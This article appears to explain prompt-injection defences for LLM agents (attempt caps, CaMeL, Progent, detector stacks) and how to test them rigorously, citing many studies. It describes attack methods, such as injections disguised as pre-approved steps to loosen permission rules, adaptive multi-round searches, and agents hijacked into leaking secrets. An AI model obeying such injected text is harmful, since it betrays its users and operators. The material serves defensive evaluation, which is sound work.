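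Limiting the number of attempts can help more, depending on how often each one succeeds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent under adaptive attack. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%, so some targets must have been much harder than others. A cap of ten attempts would have roughly halved the success rate of an attacker prepared to make a hundred.

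A cap on attempts does little if single attempts often succeed. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the most effective of six types of injection worked on a very small Qwen model about half the time, and 46% of the time when the prompt included a protective warning. Over ten attempts, the warning lowered the estimated chance of at least one success from 99.8% to 99.5%, though these estimates rest on only 24 samples each. If each attempt succeeded only one time in a thousand, a cap of ten would limit the attacker's overall chance of success to about 1%, so detectors and caps work best together.

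Caps and bans also require the operator to know who is attacking. A jailbreaker needs an account, which the provider can suspend. But Nate doesn't have an account with the company that runs the assistant, and banning his victim's account would punish the victim. The operator could limit messages from each sender, but Nate can use a new address for every attempt.

Munirathinam's engine includes a more selective limit. It keeps a running average of suspicion scores for each source. After ten inputs from a source score just below the threshold, it blocks a less suspicious input from that source that would normally pass. This targets the near misses that an attacker's search produces. An attacker can avoid the limit by spreading attempts over many sources, or by running the search on a private copy of the engine and sending only the finished attack.

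### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The designs so far all try to recognise an attack or make one harder to find. Permission-based defences assume that some injections will fool the model, and restrict what it can do afterwards. One example is the earlier rule about which addresses the email assistant may write to. Ordinary software enforces that rule, so persuasive wording makes no difference.

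CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to whole tasks. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts information from emails and web pages when the program needs it. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this record before every tool call. If the user asks for a summary of recent messages, the program contains steps for reading and summarising but none for sending. Nate's email arrives after the program has been written, so it can't add a step. Narisetty and colleagues cite the designers' results on AgentDojo, where CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

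Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. In its designers' tests, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. A language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them as new information comes in. That information may include the injection, so an adaptive attacker could try to write one that gets the rules loosened.

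Narisetty and colleagues aimed at that opening. Their injection presented the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already approved, so that the rule-writing model would permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and as the rule-writer, and ran the whole study three times:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
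| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Progent's designers had found similar rates, between 0.5% and 4.2%, when they attacked their own rule-writer on GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the gentler wording aimed at the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried one handwritten template and didn't optimise it, so this was a much weaker test than the searches Nasr and colleagues ran against detectors. Narisetty and colleagues call the result preliminary, and they work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

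With the protection in place, the agent completed far fewer of its users' tasks, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The drop in completed tasks may be partly due to having such a small model write the rules.

Deterministic checks have also done well in a tougher test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the output filter withstood the attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret when protected only by their default safety settings. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds.

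A better detector shrinks the set of texts that the stack misses. Permission rules instead shrink the set of injections that would achieve anything, because the attacker has to reach the goal through actions the rules allow. Sometimes this is easy. If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in an email, the agent has to take the account number from that email, so an attacker who can alter the invoice can redirect the payment. CaMeL and similar systems can ask the user to approve such steps, but people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this the hardest open problem for these defences.

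Permission rules also depend on correct labels. If an attacker persuades the user to paste malicious text into the chat, the system treats it as the user's own request. Information can also leak indirectly. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in its own system, one of which uses an error that the attacker triggers deliberately.

Permission rules don't prevent harm done purely through text, because there is no action to block. An agent that can't send, pay or delete anything may still give its user a false summary by following instructions in a document. Detectors are still useful against this kind of attack.

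## How should a stack of detectors be tested?

Designers usually test their own defences, and several tests in the last section used attacks too weak to tell a robust defence from a fragile one. A tester can avoid most of these problems by making the main decisions before seeing any results. Once the results are in, it's too easy to choose a threshold or a definition of success that makes the stack look better than it is.

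### Describe the attacker

The tester should begin by writing down what the attacker knows about the stack, what access and feedback they have, and how many attempts and how much computing power they can use. Calling the attacker "adaptive" isn't enough. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers use the word for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. Someone who studies Prompt Guard 2 and then sends a single email meets only the first definition. An attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists can still meet the second by sending fifty versions of an email and watching which ones work.

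For a stack, the tester also has to state the attacker's access to each member and whether all refusals look alike. A good test includes at least two attackers. One should know the whole design and have every member's weights, which comes closest to the worst case. The other should have only what a real outsider would have. If the stack stops the outsider but not the insider, its protection depends on secrecy and could disappear if the weights leak.

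### Fix the thresholds

Next, the tester sets every threshold using harmless data that appear nowhere else in the test. The thresholds should control the false positive rate of the whole stack, not of each member. The sample has to be fairly large, because a measured rate of 1% is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 harmless documents and about 0.2 with 10,000.

Goehausen and Sousa (*Gate AI*, 2026) complain that evaluations of detectors often don't disclose the threshold, or use a different one for each dataset. An operator can't vary the threshold this way, because incoming emails aren't labelled by dataset. Goehausen and Sousa scored their detector on 16 public benchmarks with one threshold, chosen to keep false positives at or below 1%. When a competitor had published its false positive rate on a dataset, they adjusted their detector to match that rate before comparing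 the two.

The complaint is fair, but Goehausen and Sousa work for the detector's vendor, Constellation Network. They acknowledge choosing the matched thresholds on the same examples they then scored, which slightly inflates their results. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the overall threshold came from separate data.

Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score is unreliable too. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the thresholds chosen this way ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. F1 on ordinary test data barely differed, but false positive rates on difficult harmless prompts varied much more. A tester who sets a limit on false positives controls that error directly.

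### Attack the assembled stack

The attack should then run against the whole stack, set up exactly as the operator would deploy it, because testing the members separately can't show how they affect one another. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 combinations of one to four defences, plus an agent with no defence. One combination marked untrusted text, removed suspicious passages with PromptArmor, checked proposed tool calls, and deleted anything that looked like a command. No fixed attack succeeded against it, but the agent completed only 5% of harmless tasks, compared with 80% without defences. The paper attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence can delete text that the next one needs to recognise a legitimate tool call.

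A simpler pair of defences, which marked the boundaries of outside content and limited the available tools, let through 0.4% of fixed attacks while the agent completed 77.5% of harmless tasks. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each stack, 8% succeeded in both cases. The two extra defences therefore added no measurable security, and with the larger stack, attacks succeeded more often than harmless tasks did. The automated attacker had at most five attempts per task, so a more persistent one might have revealed a difference between the two stacks.

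Testers should also record every member's verdict on every attempt, even after another member has blocked the input. They can then work out which attacks only one member caught, as Yang did for his gates on agents' actions. The attacker shouldn't see this log unless the real system would reveal the same information.

### Decide what counts as success

An attack should count as successful only if the injection gets past the stack and the agent does what the attacker wanted. Otherwise, a harmless message that gets past the detectors would count as a success. Reporting evasion separately helps show whether the detectors or the agent stopped an attack.

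Scoring errors can be larger than the effect of a defence. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that a popular benchmark, Agent Security Bench, added the attacker's tool to the agent's selected tools even when the agent hadn't chosen it, and counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from about 70% to 9.25%. They also found tasks in another benchmark, AgentDojo, where the injection overwrote information the user needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed the user's task even if it ignored the attacker. After they corrected such tasks and some overly strict scoring, the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

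Automatic checks can also miss successes. Jain, Hartmann and Li (*Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026) ran 945 contests between language models acting as attackers and defenders. Their main scoring rule found 108 successful attacks, or 97 without approvals of code that might have been repaired. A broader search of the defenders' output for protected information found 152. In one scenario, the main rule found no successes in 45 contests and the broader search found 24. Some of those may be false alarms, because the broader search also counts a defender that repeats information the attacker supplied. A tester should therefore read a sample of both successes and failures before trusting the totals.

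### Include no defence and the best single member

A success rate means little without the rate for the same attack on an undefended system. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) defines a defence's effect as the difference between the two. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) shows why this matters. It describes a three-layer defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Attack success on one set of questions was as follows:

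| Attacker | No defence | All three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 79% | 1% |
| Adaptive | 56% | 62% |

The adaptive attacks succeeded slightly more often with the stack than in the undefended runs. Without those runs, a reader might credit the stack with stopping 38% of the attacks.

The undefended runs also show whether the attack works when no detector is present. Narisetty and colleagues admit that the low success rate in their adaptive test may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. An attack might do well against an undefended agent and still be bad at evading detectors, so the tester should also try it on a detector that other researchers have already beaten, such as Prompt Guard 2. If the attack fails there too, its failure against a stack is very little evidence that the stack is strong.

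The strongest single detector should also be tested alone, because an operator could deploy only that one. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) includes all of these comparisons, although it studies jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Its adaptive attacker faced an undefended model, the two best single defences and the full stack. The stack lowered attack success by 29.3 percentage points, but tests with fixed prompts had made the defences look roughly three times as protective as they were against an attacker with ten attempts. For each additional percentage point of harmless requests refused, the stack lowered attack success by only 2.9 points, compared with 6.3 for spotlighting and 11.7 for a simple reminder to the model.

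For each setup, the tester should report how many harmless inputs the system refuses, how many ordinary tasks it completes, how long they take and what they cost. Readers need to consider these figures together. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the undefended agent took 15 seconds per harmless task, and a stack of two defences took more than 15 minutes. A stack of four defences, including those two, took only 11 seconds, presumably because it stopped most tasks before finishing them.

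### Report success by number of attempts

A single success rate hides how quickly the attacker improves. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, the attacker controls one input in each of 21 scenarios, such as an author's reply to reviewers or a support ticket. It can try up to 15 times, seeing its earlier attempts and the defender's answers, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones. The defenders were language models with no detectors around them. These are the shares of contests the attackers had won after each number of rounds:

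| Rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

In the earlier abstract for ICML 2026, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. By either set of figures, all three models would have looked almost perfectly secure if the test had scored only the first attempt. The overall success rate was still rising at round 15, so the last row isn't an upper limit.

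Part of the rise comes from having more chances, but attackers also learn from earlier attempts. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts each won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they could not. Sending 15 unrelated injections is therefore a much weaker test than letting an attacker learn over 15 attempts.

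The tester should also repeat the whole attack with new random seeds, because a stack may withstand a single run by chance. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs against the same model, only 67% of the replays succeeded.

Different attackers also find different weaknesses. GPT-5.4 was the least successful attacker overall, but it won all five contests in which it tried to get free goods from a game merchant played by Gemini. Opus, the most successful attacker overall, won none of its five contests against the same merchant. Three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also had three times as many contests, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain.

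### Escalate the attack

A tester with a limited budget can begin with cheap attacks and use stronger ones only where the cheap ones fail. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this in three stages. They first used AgentDojo's existing attacks, then seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information, and finally a language model that knew about the defence and refined its injections over ten rounds. They tested PromptArmor and their own defence, the Sanitizer, in which a language model rewrites whatever a tool returns and leaves out any injection. These are the cumulative success rates on AgentDojo's Slack tasks:

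| Defence | Existing attacks | After deceptive templates | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 72% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 30% |

The Sanitizer had looked perfect against the existing attacks. The table also shows that an attack needn't be adaptive to expose a weakness, since the fixed templates accounted for most of the successful attacks on PromptArmor. The adaptive attack added only 3.5 points against PromptArmor, but it was tried only on the 28% of cases where every other attack had failed, so the small gain doesn't show that it was weak. Escalation is an efficient way to find failures, but to compare attack methods, the tester has to run each one on all the cases.

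### Count strategies as well as attacks

Automated tools can make a test look thorough by producing thousands of successful injections, but many of these may really be the same attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues ran two attack-writing tools against a small Qwen model. PISmith found 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The strongest new attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 of 40 against the copy trained on the smaller one.

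With only 40 tasks, that gap could be due to chance. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested, so it gave no reliable advantage. He et al. suggest that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick on task after task. Both tools include incentives for variety, but these reward differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had found that the tool could earn these rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

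To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to identify the strategies in each collection and rate how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. For both tools, the ratings stopped improving early in training, while the number of successful injections kept growing. The ratings are only a rough measure of coverage because they depend on a language model's judgement.

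The same problem affects tests of detectors. A stack that blocks 7,000 versions of "the task is complete, now do this" has passed something closer to one test than to 7,000. The tester should group attacks by how they try to redirect the agent and report a success rate for each group. Nate's email would belong to one group, ordinary requests from a colleague, however many times a tool rewrote it.

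### Use static tests for what they can show

Static tests are still useful for finding some failures. On Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench, one detector caught almost every injection in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in code. Anyone protecting a coding agent would want to know that, and finding it doesn't require an adaptive attack. Because the data don't change, an operator can also rerun the test after each update to check whether anything has got worse.

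Static tests measure false alarms especially well, since ordinary users aren't trying to trigger them. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 still flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics that PIDS-Bench draws from public sources. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of those prompts. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

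A good score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how a detector would fare against an attacker who gets feedback. PIDS-Bench also can't show how many of the missed injections would have worked, because it tests only the detector.

### Interpret zero successes

Suppose the tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

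p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, this gives about 1%. The true success rate could therefore be almost 1% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but rewordings of one injection are not. If the 300 attempts consist of ten rewordings on each of 30 tasks, they could be worth little more than 30 independent attempts, for which the bound is about 10%. When the attacker learns from failures, the probability of success also changes from one attempt to the next, so the tester should treat each complete search as a single trial. If 300 independent searches of 500 attempts each all fail, the bound is about 1% per search.

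Even then, the bound applies only to that attacker, with that method and budget, on tasks like those in the test. Someone with a better method might do better. One successful attack is enough to prove that a stack can be beaten, but no experiment can prove that a stack is robust, because testers can't try every possible text and an injection they missed might work. A mathematical proof could rule out every attack of a certain kind, but only if its assumptions hold.

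### A decisive comparison

A more practical goal is to find out whether a stack resists attack better than its strongest member. With a stack of three detectors, for example, the tester first attacks each detector on practice tasks to find the strongest, then compares that detector with the stack on the final tasks. Choosing the strongest on the final tasks instead would favour a detector that did well there by chance.

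The tester then adjusts both the single detector and the stack to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless documents from the operator's own traffic, and confirms the rates on another 10,000. If the stack doesn't resist attacks better than the single detector at that rate, the operator could get the same protection from the single detector.

The main test uses 300 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For each combination, the tester runs separate attack searches against the undefended agent, the single detector and the stack. Each search gets 500 attempts and the same amount of computing power, and the tester spends equal time tuning the attack for each target. The search against the stack should use a joint objective that covers all its detectors, because reusing attacks built for the single detector would only measure whether those attacks transfer. The tester repeats everything with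 several random seeds and at least two attack methods, and ideally with skilled human attackers as well.

Suppose the attacker beats the single detector on 180 combinations and the stack on 150 in one full run. Only the single detector fails on 60 combinations, and only the stack fails on 30. The stack lowers attack success by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. That would be good evidence that the stack helps against this attacker, and the operator could weigh the gain against the extra delay and cost.

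How an attacker's success rate rises with the number of attempts may matter more than the total. If the stack does much better than a single detector after 20 attempts but no better after 500, it mainly slows the attacker down. That could still be useful if the operator can limit how often an attacker tries. It would be much less useful if the attacker can download all three detectors and make most of those attempts offline.
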